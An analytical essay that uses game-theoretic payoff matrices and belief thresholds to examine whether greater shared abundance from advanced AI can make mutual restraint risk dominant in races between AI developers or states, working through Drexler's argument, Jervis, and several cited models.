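# Can greater shared abundance alone make mutual AI restraint risk dominant?

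## Joint restraint, joint racing and the belief that decides between them

Two companies, or two states, are developing advanced AI. Each can go as fast as possible, or hold back by pausing development or keeping it to a pace it judges safe. Both may prefer mutual restraint to a race but still race, because whoever holds back alone falls behind. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a simple model of such situations, with two players and two options each. This model can be used to calculate how confident a player must be that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better option.

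Advanced AI may also make far more resources available. If rivals can share those resources by holding back together, joint restraint becomes more valuable, and we would probably expect each rival to need less confidence that the other will hold back. If the required confidence falls below one half, game theorists call joint restraint *risk dominant*. Whether abundance alone can lower it that far depends on simple algebra that is easy to get wrong.

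### The four payoffs

The two options are restraint and racing. For companies, restraint could mean what *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) calls cooperation, which is keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development while competing on everything else. It could also mean a slower pace of work, as in the title of "Pacing the frontier", a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). For states, restraint could mean a moratorium on superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability), the option in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). It could also mean a verifiable limit on one kind of system, such as the autonomous strike drones in a scenario from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety benchmark built on classic games.

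Each player then faces four possible outcomes, which game theorists usually label R for reward, T for temptation, S for the sucker's payoff and P for punishment.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The player restrains** | R | S |
| **The player races** | T | P |

A payoff measures how good an outcome is for the player when everything is counted, including money, power, safety, and the chance that a hurried system causes a disaster. P, for example, is an average over winning the race, losing it, and losing everything because of it. Askell and colleagues assume that the payoffs already reflect a player's attitude to risk, and the algebra depends on that assumption.

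One of the cells is surprisingly easy to forget. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The memo covers three cases. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage (T). If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage (S). If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off (P). The memo's author concluded that the balance of advantage lay with building. He never mentioned the case where neither country built (R), so he had nothing to compare with T. Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

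Most of what matters about the four payoffs is in two differences between them:

- x = R − T, the cost of breaking joint restraint. This is what a player loses by racing when the rival restrains.
- y = P − S, the cost of restraining alone. This is what a player loses by restraining when the rival races.

Suppose x and y are both positive. Then each player does best by doing whatever the rival does, and the game is a stag hunt, or assurance game. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one of them runs off after a hare, he gets a small meal and the others get nothing. Every hunter likes the stag best, so he has a reason to leave only if he suspects that someone else will.

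If x is negative while y stays positive, racing is better whatever the rival does. As long as both players still prefer joint restraint to a joint race, this is the prisoner's dilemma. The drone scenario in *GT-HarmBench* is an example. A joint limit leaves both states roughly equal, but a state that accelerates while the other keeps to the limit gains a decisive edge in the air. Jervis writes that the prisoner's dilemma has "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect". The defensive incentive is y, which stag hunts also have, and the offensive incentive is a negative x.

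Writers on AI disagree about the sign of x. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes a pro-racing view that the pace of AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the dominant choice (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do). *GT-HarmBench* classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues fall somewhere in between. Their "race to the bottom" on safety has a single equilibrium, which makes it look like a prisoner's dilemma, but they define a collective action problem more loosely, as one where each agent thinks defection pays *given what it expects the others to do*. A stag hunt among players who distrust each other also fits that definition.

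*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models an AI race in which restraint has no appeal within a single round. The payoffs for a round are T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6, so x is −1.4. Because P is higher than R, two players who both develop unsafely are better off than two who are both careful, an ordering that game theorists call Deadlock. The dilemma appears only over the whole race, because unsafe development builds up a risk of losing what the player has gained. Two players who are always safe end with 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss, which falls below 59 once the risk passes about 13 percent. Whether a model favours joint restraint over a joint race therefore depends on its assumptions, usually on how dangerous it makes the race.

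### The belief threshold

Let p be the probability, in the player's own estimation, that the rival will restrain. Restraint then brings R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p, for an expected payoff of

p·R + (1 − p)·S.

Racing brings T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p:

p·T + (1 − p)·P.

Restraint is the better choice when the first expression is larger than the second. Collect the terms with p on one side and the terms with 1 − p on the other, and the condition becomes

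p·(R − T) > (1 − p)·(P − S), or p·x > (1 − p)·y.

On the left is the loss that restraint avoids if the rival turns out to be restrained, weighted by how likely that is. On the right is the loss that restraint incurs if the rival turns out to be racing, weighted the same way. Multiplying out the right side gives p·x > y − p·y, and so p·(x + y) > y. In a stag hunt x + y is positive, so dividing by it keeps the inequality pointing the same way:

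p > y / (x + y).

The quantity on the right is the belief threshold, p* = y/(x + y). The player should restrain if the probability that the rival restrains is above this threshold, and race if it is below. Equivalently, restraint is worth it if the odds that the rival restrains are better than y to x. If the player loses three times as much by restraining alone as by breaking joint restraint, those odds must be better than three to one, which is a probability above 0.75.

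In a prisoner's dilemma the same inequality has no solution. With x negative and y positive, p·x is never above zero and (1 − p)·y is never below it, so even complete certainty that the rival will restrain doesn't justify restraint. Anything that is supposed to help must first lift R above T. Only then is there a threshold to talk about. (There is a happier case in which x is positive and y is negative. Restraint is then better whatever the rival does, and belief drops out of the matter.)

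The formula explains some behaviour that might otherwise look irrational. Jervis points out that if going without food that day means starvation, a hunter is likely to desert the stag hunt even if he likes venison and has a lot of trust in his companions. Here S is terrible, so y is enormous. With x = 1 and y = 99, the hunter needs to be 99 percent sure of the others, and "a lot of trust" may well be less than that. Jervis's other example is the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the American margin of safety was wide enough to keep the country out of danger even if Russia gained a lead. Advocates thought that if Russia got the bomb first, catastrophe was all but certain. The two camps could have agreed on how likely Russia was to hold back and still disagreed about the programme, because they assumed different values of S.

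A higher R or S lowers the threshold, and a higher T or P raises it. Jervis lists the same effects for states: cooperation is more likely when the gains from mutual cooperation grow, when being exploited does less harm, when exploiting the other side brings less, and when mutual non-cooperation does more harm. From a table like the one above, Askell and colleagues derive five factors for AI companies: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. In the notation used here, trust is p, the belief a player has, while the other four factors act on p*, the belief a player needs, through R, S, T and P respectively.

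### Risk dominance and payoff dominance

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. A stag hunt has two such equilibria in which the players don't randomise, joint restraint and joint racing, so the definition doesn't determine which one they will reach. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) develops criteria for choosing between equilibria, and two of them matter here.

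An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Joint restraint is payoff dominant whenever R is greater than P.

Risk dominance is about how dangerous it is to play one's part in an equilibrium while unsure of the other player. As van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, explains, Harsanyi and Selten measure it by what each player would lose by departing from the equilibrium alone. Those losses are x at joint restraint and y at joint racing. One multiplies the two players' losses at each equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. If the players have identical payoffs, the products are x² and y², so restraint is risk dominant exactly when x > y. That is the same as p* < 1/2. Writing out x and y gives R − T > P − S, and moving terms across gives a version that needs no fractions:

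R + S > T + P.

A player who thought the rival equally likely to restrain or race would use this sum test, because restraint would then bring (R + S)/2 on average and racing (T + P)/2. *Playing it Safe* (2023) describes the risk-dominant action as the best one for the majority of beliefs. If p* is 0.4, restraint is best for every belief from 0.4 up to 1, which is 60 percent of the range. Real rivals may have no particular reason to care about one half.

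An equilibrium can be payoff dominant without being risk dominant. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* gives an example based on Rousseau's hunters, in which two hunters share a stag worth 10 or each catch a hare worth 3. So R = 5, S = 0, and T and P are both 3. Hunting stag is payoff dominant because both hunters prefer 5 to 3, but hunting hare is risk dominant because T + P is 6 and R + S is only 5. A hunter does better by hunting stag only if the probability that the other does too is above 3/5. When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, arguing that rational players can rely on collective rationality. Van Damme doesn't find their arguments fully convincing, and Harsanyi himself switched to risk dominance in 1995.

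When the players differ, each has its own threshold, and joint restraint is risk dominant if the two thresholds add up to less than one. For example, if a leading developer has x = 7 and y = 3, and a follower has x = 4 and y = 6, their thresholds are 0.3 and 0.6. These add up to 0.9, so restraint is risk dominant. But the follower still needs to be more than 60 percent confident that the leader will show restraint, so with unequal players, joint restraint can be risk dominant even when one of them is reluctant.

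### Raising one payoff, and raising all four

A symmetric game with R = 5, T = 4, P = 3 and S = 0 is a stag hunt, since x = 1 and y = 3, and joint restraint is payoff dominant. The threshold is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. A player who thinks the rival is 70 percent likely to restrain should therefore race. If both players think so, both race and each gets 3 instead of 5.

Next, let R rise and leave the other three payoffs where they are.

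| R | x = R − 4 | y | p* | R + S against T + P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 5 against 7 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 | 6 against 7 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 7 against 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 8 against 7 |

At R = 7 neither equilibrium risk dominates the other, and at R = 8 restraint does. The player with a 70 percent belief switches to restraint earlier, between R = 5 and R = 6. Each further unit of R lowers the threshold p* by less than the one before. The threshold falls to 0.10 only at R = 31, and no finite R brings it to zero, because a player who restrains alone still loses 3.

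All four rows have the same order of payoffs, R above T above P above S. Published matrices for AI races are often meant to show only the order of the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI*, for example, warns against putting much weight on its numbers beyond their ordering. The order is enough to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma, but not to tell whether the threshold is 0.75 or 0.43, and therefore which equilibrium is risk dominant.

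So a larger R is enough, if only R grows. Suppose instead that all four payoffs grow tenfold, to 50, 40, 30 and 0. Joint restraint is now worth 50, ten times what it was, and x has gone from 1 to 10. But y has gone from 3 to 30, and the threshold is 30/(10 + 30), which is 0.75 again. For any positive multiplier k,

k·y / (k·x + k·y) = y / (x + y).

Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the confidence a player needs either. If each payoff rises by 10, the payoffs become 15, 14, 13 and 10. The player is better off in every case, including restraining alone, but x and y are still 1 and 3 because the extra 10 cancels in each subtraction. The player therefore still needs 75 percent confidence.

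In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, this follows from best-reply invariance, one of the axioms from which they derive risk dominance. Under this axiom, if the best choice at every belief is the same in two games, then the same equilibrium is risk dominant in both. Multiplying or shifting all the payoffs changes how much is at stake but not the best choice at any belief.

The invariance covers only multiplication and addition. *Playing it Safe* gives an example in which one action brings 16 or 0, depending on the other player, and the alternative brings 7 or 8. At even odds the averages are 8 and 7.5, so the first action is risk dominant. If the players value each amount at its square root, the averages become 2 and about 2.74, and the safer alternative is risk dominant. Multiplying the money by ten therefore multiplies the payoff by ten only for someone who values money linearly.

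Under another of Harsanyi and Selten's axioms, payoff monotonicity, raising a player's payoff at a risk-dominant equilibrium keeps it risk dominant, and doing so at a tied equilibrium makes it risk dominant, *provided that all the other payoffs stay the same*. The table in which R rises from 5 to 8 meets this condition because only R changes, whereas multiplying every payoff by ten violates it. An argument that abundance favours restraint, such as the one made by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, needs the extra resources to act more like the rise in R than like the multiplication. It therefore depends on which of the four payoffs abundance changes.

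## The argument that abundance favours restraint

Drexler's argument begins with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that whatever one gains, the other loses. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler asked how that contest changes if AI is about to make the stock a thousand times larger. He returned to the question in a 2024 essay, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. The title refers to the economic term "Pareto-preferred", which describes a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A Paretotopian future would leave almost everyone better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

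The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could multiply the total resources available by something like a thousand.
2. Extra resources are worth less to a party the more it already has.
3. After an expansion that large, taking 90 percent of the total instead of 50 percent adds little beside what the expansion itself brings.
4. A party that tries to grab most of the total provokes opposition, and the conflict could destroy more than the grab would gain.
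5. One party's larger holdings need not threaten another party's security.

Drexler concludes that each party should aim for a division that looks at least reasonably fair to the others.

### Fifty percent more, and a thousand times more

Ordinary economic growth is too slow to have this effect. Drexler puts it at about 3.5 percent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes around 200 years, which is much further ahead than any government plans. He expects AI to produce the whole increase within the period that decision-makers plan for.

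He compares a small expansion with a very large one. Suppose A and B each hold half a unit of resources and the total then grows. A could be greedy by keeping all the growth and leaving B's half unit alone, or by taking 90 percent of everything.

| Total after growth | Equal split | A keeps all the growth | A takes 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 each | A 1, B 0.5 | A 1.35, B 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 500 each | A 999.5, B 0.5 | A 900, B 100 |

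If the total grows by half and A takes 90 percent, B loses more than two-thirds of what it had. Drexler accepts that both sides still have strong reasons to be aggressive in that case. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same 90 percent share leaves B with 200 times what it had. A then harms B more by keeping all the growth than by taking 90 percent of the total, whereas the reverse is true when the total grows by only half.

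Measured in resources, though, A's temptation has grown. Moving from an equal split to 90 percent gains A 0.6 units in the first case and 400 in the second. The temptation shrinks only if A values later units much less than early ones, so the argument depends heavily on the premise that extra resources are worth less and less.

Drexler illustrates this premise with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling is worth the same. This doesn't quite support the premise, because moving from 50 to 90 percent multiplies A's holdings by 1.8 whatever the total is, so the gain in utility is the same at every level of abundance. A footnote in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* suggests a way to address this. Someone who receives $100,000 a year for personal consumption could be offered $200,000 instead, or a choice between $100 million and $200 million. The two doublings are equal on a logarithmic scale,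 but most people would care far more about the first. Drexler infers that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which someone judges it. He adds that decision-makers must therefore face the whole expansion as a single decision, because they would judge a series of small decisions from increasingly rich positions.

The footnote is convincing about personal consumption, but it less clearly applies to a state or a company, which can keep spending on rivalry after everyone in it is comfortable. Drexler himself says the value people place on power over others "remains problematic".

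### What the premises do to the four payoffs

The simplest way to put abundance into the game is to let it raise R and nothing else. If it adds an amount G to R, the threshold becomes

p* = y / (x + G + y),

which falls towards zero as G grows. In the earlier example with x = 1 and y = 3, a G of 2 brings the threshold down to one half and a G of 96 brings it down to 0.03. It would hardly take a thousandfold expansion to make restraint risk dominant. One qualification is that G measures value to the player and not resources. Drexler counts the fact that some desires are satiable in favour of cooperation, but satiable desires also put a ceiling on G, and then the threshold stops falling at some point above zero.

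However, his premises don't describe this case, because a party that takes 90 percent of a thousandfold total enjoys the abundance too. The premises about resources support the claim that T is only slightly larger than R. But if racing alone is even slightly better than joint restraint, x is negative and no degree of confidence in the rival justifies restraint.

Drexler later published a payoff table with this feature in *Coercive Cooperation*, which appeared in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in May 2025. Two great powers each choose between cooperation (seeking defensive stability) and domination (seeking offensive superiority). If both cooperate, each gets 95. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek it, the entry is "±100?", for persistent existential uncertainty. The gap between 95 and 100 is small because Drexler applies his earlier argument about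 abundance. He admits in a note that this may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary".

He says that with mutual confidence and informed, rational choice, states would cooperate. Taken literally, the numbers don't support this, because a state that was certain of its rival's cooperation would still gain 5 by seeking domination. If a joint race averages zero, then x is −5 and y is 100, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

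The premise about conflict can repair this, because it makes the payoff of 100 uncertain. Suppose that a lone bid for domination fails with probability f, and that failure gives the bidder a payoff of −100. Then T = 100 − 200f, which drops below 95 once f passes 2.5 percent, so even a slight risk of failure turns the dilemma into a stag hunt. Risk dominance requires a much higher risk, because x = 200f − 5 has to exceed y = 100, which happens only when f is above 52.5 percent. This threshold is high because the loss from restraining alone, y, is large. If stable defences reduced y from 100 to 20, a failure rate above 12.5 percent would be enough.

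To achieve the same thing without changes in conflict or defence, abundance would have to raise the payoff from mutual restraint far more than the other payoffs. With T, S and P as in Drexler's table, p* is 100/R, so restraint becomes risk dominant once R passes 200, when cooperation would be worth more than twice as much as winning everything.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the premises about conflict and security, which aren't really about abundance. On the risk of conflict, *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, another of Drexler's 2025 essays, gives a plausible reason for a fairly high f. Even experts disagree about what current AI systems can do, and some research is secret, so no power can be sure that a bid for dominance would work. Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether a rival is restraining itself, which would tend to lower p, the belief a player actually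 has.

The security premise is harder to accept for a state that holds back alone. In *Coercive Cooperation*, advanced AI designs the stable defences, states deploy them in very large numbers, and each side can verify what the other has. A state that had stopped developing AI while its rival carried on would presumably lack these defences. The premise helps most when both sides are already building defences, but y measures the outcome when only one side has held back.

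### The gain from cooperation is one lever among several

Jervis and Askell et al. both separate the gain from cooperation from the temptation to race alone and the loss from restraining alone. The distinction matters because a larger prize can move these factors in opposite directions. Askell et al. expect a worse collective action problem when winning a race is worth much more than losing it, since this increases both the temptation to race alone and the loss from restraining alone. A larger prize that goes mainly to the winner increases both.

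Jervis thinks that a large R can keep the peace. When Ethiopia asked for guarantees that the neighbouring Territory of the Afars and the Issas wouldn't join a hostile alliance after independence, a spokesman for the Territory replied that the railway linking them was already the best possible guarantee. The Territory couldn't do without the revenue. But Jervis thinks that for states with large and diverse economies, the gains from trade are rarely, if ever, enough to prevent war. His examples are the economic ties among the powers of 1914 and the trade between Japan and the United States before the Second World War.

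A large gain from cooperation can even give one partner leverage over the other. Jervis recalls that de Gaulle threatened to break up the Common Market unless his partners gave way, and the threat worked because they valued the market so much. If two AI powers expected enormous shared gains, one could likewise threaten to resume racing unless it received more than half. The two-by-two game can't represent this bargaining, because it fixes R before anyone chooses.

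Other changes can favour restraint without any increase in R. Jervis discusses a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair payment for their property if they left the country. He expected the guarantee to make them more likely to stay. Many were willing to stay if most of the others did, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave, when property would fetch less. The guarantee would have reduced the loss from staying too long, which in the terms of the game raises S, without making life in Rhodesia any better for those who stayed together.

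Several payoffs may also have to change at once. In a later article on how great powers came to manage their affairs jointly after major wars, Jervis attributes the change largely to the greater harm of letting the coalition break up, which lowered P. States also had less to fear from another's defection, which raised S, and fewer reasons to defect themselves, which lowered T. Greater wealth from cooperation isn't part of the explanation.

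*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a model from the research organisation RAND in which a high R is not enough to produce restraint. The United States and China play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma over advanced AI. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth of any outcome, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

### Whether restraint delivers the abundance

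The argument so far assumes that joint restraint produces the abundance. Whether it does depends on what the parties agree not to do. Drexler would have them redirect their competition towards defensive systems and verification, carrying over the work already done on AI, rather than pause development. *Coercive Cooperation* contrasts this proposal with arms agreements that try to stop a race. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he prefers to continue present policies in the near term and switch to cooperation at a late stage. His payoff of 95 is therefore for two powers that already have advanced AI and have agreed not to use it for domination, and it does not carry over to two powers that have agreed not to build it.

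A full halt delivers none of the abundance while it lasts. Each side keeps its present position, avoids catastrophe, and perhaps gets a chance of abundance after the halt ends. These benefits may well be worth having, but greater abundance raises R only through that later chance, and raises it very little if the halt is long or has no agreed end.

Slower joint development, which is closer to what Askell and colleagues mean by cooperation, delays the abundance. They expect responsible development to take more time and money than incautious development, and some safety decisions mean giving up revenue altogether, such as refusing to build a lucrative system that might threaten civil liberties. They also quote OpenAI's 2018 commitment to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. If rivals honoured such a commitment, development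 might not slow much, though they would still have to settle who gets what.

Rivals could also restrain the design of AI rather than its speed. In his 2018 talk, Drexler described AI systems as services that perform particular tasks in bounded time with bounded resources. Together these services could become comprehensive, because one of them would develop new services. Automated research would then speed up technology as a whole without needing a single general agent that improves itself. If such systems are safer and nearly as productive, rivals could forgo the dangerous designs and still get most of the abundance on time. R would then be almost as large as Drexler wants. Both conditions are open to doubt, though, and if the forbidden designs turned out to be much more productive, T would grow with the gap in productivity.

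Delay lowers R by an amount that depends on the player's patience. Suppose T = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, and joint restraint is worth 5 today plus another 5 from abundance. If the extra 5 comes immediately, p* is 0.33. If it comes ten years later and the player discounts the future by 3 percent a year, it is worth 3.7 now and p* is 0.39. Restraint would still be risk dominant for a player that patient, but some decision-makers could be much less patient. A commenter on a LessWrong post about AI races points out that getting superintelligence quickly could decide whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Someone who thinks this way may see a delay of a few decades as losing nearly all of the benefit.

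Doubts about later sharing can weaken the case for restraint more than delay does. Jervis writes that even decision-makers committed to an arrangement "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Suppose the player in the last example thinks there is only an even chance that the rival will share the abundance. If the player risks losing only the extra gain, R falls to about 6.9 and p* rises to 0.51. If the rival might instead use its new strength to leave the player with nothing, R falls to about 4.4 and p* rises to 0.89. The player may expect perfect restraint today and still hesitate because it doubts how the rival will act in ten years.

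Jervis proposes reducing this kind of distrust by breaking one large transaction into many small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it hasn't. This is hard to reconcile with Drexler's footnote, in which a larger share looks unimportant because decision-makers face the whole expansion at once. If they take it in small steps, each step resembles the 50 percent expansion, where it is still worth competing for a larger share. Drexler himself says in *Coercive Cooperation* that realistic paths out of an arms race must be incremental. Very fast progress would remove the small steps, but Askell and colleagues note that it would also make development more like a game played once, with less reason to cooperate.

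### A race in which a joint pause pays nothing

The post that drew the comment about old age is *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, published on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Its model shows the effect of a bigger prize when restraint means a full halt. The post responds to Hunter Ash's claim on Twitter that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". It follows earlier work by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) also disputes the arms race picture, arguing that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish player.

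In the model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither does, nothing happens and both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability d that the builder loses control, and both sides then suffer a catastrophe of size D. Otherwise the builder wins W and the other side loses the same amount. If both build, each has an even chance of getting there first, and the winner faces the same risk of losing control. The payoffs are

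R = 0

T = (1 − d)·W − d·D

S = −(1 − d)·W − d·D

P = −d·D

Winning and losing cancel out in P because they are equally likely and equally large.

Restraint can be an equilibrium only if T is below zero, which requires d to exceed W/(W + D), the threshold labelled q* in the post. If W = 1 and D = 9, q* is 0.10, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of catastrophe is under 10 percent and a stag hunt when it is over. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1 percent. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement to pause is at least possible in the game-theoretic sense.

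The post's q* is easy to confuse with p*. It is a probability of catastrophe, whereas the belief threshold is a probability that the rival will restrain. They are related, because subtracting the payoffs gives y = (1 − d)·W and x + y = d·D, and therefore

p* = (1 − d)·W / (d·D).

At the crossover, p* equals 1, so a player would have to be certain that its rival would hold back before restraint was as good as racing. The post stops at the crossover, but its payoffs also determine when restraint is risk dominant, which is when p* falls below one half. With W = 1 and D = 9, this happens once d exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. For risks between 0.10 and 0.18, a pause agreement is possible but racing is still risk dominant.

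Suppose abundance doubles the winner's prize to W = 2, while the loser's loss stays at 1 and the catastrophe at 9. The post always makes the loss as large as the win, but holding the loss fixed isolates the effect of a larger prize. The thresholds below again follow from the payoffs and don't appear in the post. The race becomes a stag hunt only above d = 0.18, and restraint becomes risk dominant only above 0.28. If the loser's loss doubles too, as the post assumes, restraint becomes risk dominant only above 0.31.

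| Risk of catastrophe, d | p* with W = 1, loss 1 | p* with W = 2, loss 1 | p* with W = 2, loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.63 | none (racing always better) | none (racing always better) |
| 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, doubling the prize raises the confidence a player needs in its rival to choose restraint from 44 percent to about 86 percent. Abundance works against restraint here because the players receive none of it if they both pause.

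The post correctly notes that the size of the loser's loss has no effect on q*, so Ash's fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement remains possible, but the fear raises the belief threshold p*, so Ash needs more confidence to keep to it. With W = 1 and d = 0.20, increasing the loser's loss from 1 to 5 raises p* from 0.44 to 0.71.

The commenter who raised the point about old age also suggests that the gain from winning could equal or exceed the loss from catastrophe, because the winner could use the whole reachable universe's resources for its own values. If W = D, the crossover rises to 50 percent and restraint is risk dominant only above 67 percent. Ash's claim that doom has to be well above 50 percent would then be about right, because the prize is so large. The commenter doubts that real decision-makers weigh outcomes this way.

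A bigger prize could help restraint in this model if joint restraint had a positive payoff. In the earlier case of W = 2, a loss of 1 and a 20 percent risk, suppose that the two sides develop AI together, carefully, and each receives half of the prize. R is now 1, which raises x from 0.2 to 1.2. Since y is also 1.2, p* is exactly one half. This assumes that the split is even, immediate, certain and free of danger. If the careful joint project still had a 5 percent chance of ending in the same catastrophe, R would be 0.5 and p* would be 0.63.

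## When a lone racer can capture the same abundance

If a lone racer can win the same abundance that joint restraint would bring, increasing that abundance strengthens the incentives both to restrain and to race. It favors restraint only if it raises the loss from breaking joint restraint, x, faster than the loss from restraining alone, y, and the result depends heavily on how "faster" is defined.

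### Growing by the same proportion or by the same amount

Dividing the top and bottom of p* = y/(x + y) by y gives

p* = 1 / (1 + x/y).

The threshold p* therefore depends only on the ratio of x to y. While both are positive, greater abundance A lowers p* exactly when x grows by a larger proportion than y. This condition is x′/x > y′/y, where x′ and y′ are the rates of change of x and y with respect to A.

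With x = 1 and y = 3 again, p* is 0.75, and multiplying both by the same factor leaves it there. If abundance instead adds 2 to each, x triples while y grows by only two-thirds, and p* falls to 0.63. Adding 20 to each lowers it to 0.52. But no equal addition can lower p* to one half, because y stays 2 units larger than x, and restraint becomes risk dominant only when x exceeds y.

Abundance can also reduce x, which is R − T, if it raises a lone racer's payoff (T) more than the payoff from joint restraint (R). In the final payoff table of *Against racing to AGI*, each player gets 5 if both show restraint and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 3 and a lone restrainer gets 0. Taken at face value, these numbers give x = 2, y = 1 and a threshold of one third. If the lone racer got 4.5, the threshold would be two-thirds, and above 5 the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The low payoff of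 3 reflects the view that racing is dangerous even for the winner. Someone who expects the winner to own most of the future economy would assign the lone racer a much higher payoff.

### A model of capture

To see what abundance does to that cell, suppose that two players can share a total abundance A or race for it:

- If both restrain, each gets A/2.
- Any race ends in catastrophe with probability d. A catastrophe costs each player D and leaves no abundance to divide.
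- If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets a share w of the abundance and the loser gets 1 − w. The loser also suffers a fixed subjugation loss L from being at the winner's mercy.
- A lone racer always wins. In a joint race, each player wins half the time.

Utility is linear in resources, so the last unit is worth as much as the first (players who value later units less, or who care about rank, need a different model). The payoffs are

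R = A/2

T = (1 − d)·wA − d·D

S = (1 − d)·[(1 − w)·A − L] − d·D

P = (1 − d)·(A − L)/2 − d·D

Subtracting T from R and S from P gives the two costs:

x = A·[1/2 − (1 − d)·w] + d·D

y = (1 − d)·[(w − 1/2)·A + L/2]

When these are added together, w drops out:

x + y = d·(A/2 + D) + (1 − d)·L/2.

So a higher capture share takes from x exactly what it adds to y, and the amount it moves is proportional to A.

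As an illustration, let d = 0.1, D = 100 and L = 40. These numbers are not estimates. Without abundance, x is 10 and y is 18, so p* is 0.64. The game is then a stag hunt in which racing is risk dominant. The table shows how p* changes as abundance grows.

| Capture share, w | A = 0 | A = 10 | A = 100 | A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
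| 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.82 | none (racing always better) |
| 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.79 | none (racing always better) | none (racing always better) |

In the first row, the winner and the loser end up with the same resources, so they compete only over L. Because L is fixed, y stays at 18 however rich the players become. Meanwhile x grows, because a catastrophe would now destroy the abundance as well. At A = 1,000, each player's share is 500, and a 10 percent chance of losing it is an expected loss of 50. The risk of subjugation therefore matters much less relative to the risk of catastrophe than it did before.

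With w = 0.6, the players compete for the abundance itself. The winner's lead over the loser grows in proportion to A, from 20 units at A = 100 to 200 at A = 1,000. At A = 1,000, a player who breaks joint restraint gives up a certain 500 for a 90 percent chance of 600, which has an expected value of 540. Subtracting 10 for the expected harm from catastrophe leaves 530, still 30 more than restraint offers. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once A passes 250, or once A passes 25 if the winner takes everything.

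Even in the first row, greater abundance favours restraint only because a race might destroy it. With w = 0.5 and no risk of catastrophe, each player gets half of A whatever anyone does, so A cancels out of both costs.

### The critical share

Restraint is risk dominant when x > y. Collecting the terms in A on one side gives

A·[1/2 + (1 − d)/2 − 2(1 − d)·w] > (1 − d)·L/2 − d·D.

The right-hand side doesn't change as A grows. If the expression in square brackets is positive, a large enough A will satisfy the inequality. That requires

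w < 1/4 + 1/[4(1 − d)].

| Probability that a race ends in catastrophe, d | Critical share | Winner's holdings as a multiple of the loser's at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | no limit |

As the last column shows, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, no amount of abundance makes restraint risk dominant if the winner ends up more than about 12 percent richer than the loser. If the winner takes everything, restraint can be risk dominant only if the risk of catastrophe is above two-thirds.

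The sizes of L and D affect how much abundance is needed to make restraint risk dominant, but not the critical share. In the example, the amount needed is 160 units at w = 0.50 and about 570 at w = 0.52. Just above the critical share, abundance still lowers p* a little, but never to one half. Once w reaches about 0.54, abundance raises p*, and from about w = 0.56, enough abundance produces a prisoner's dilemma.

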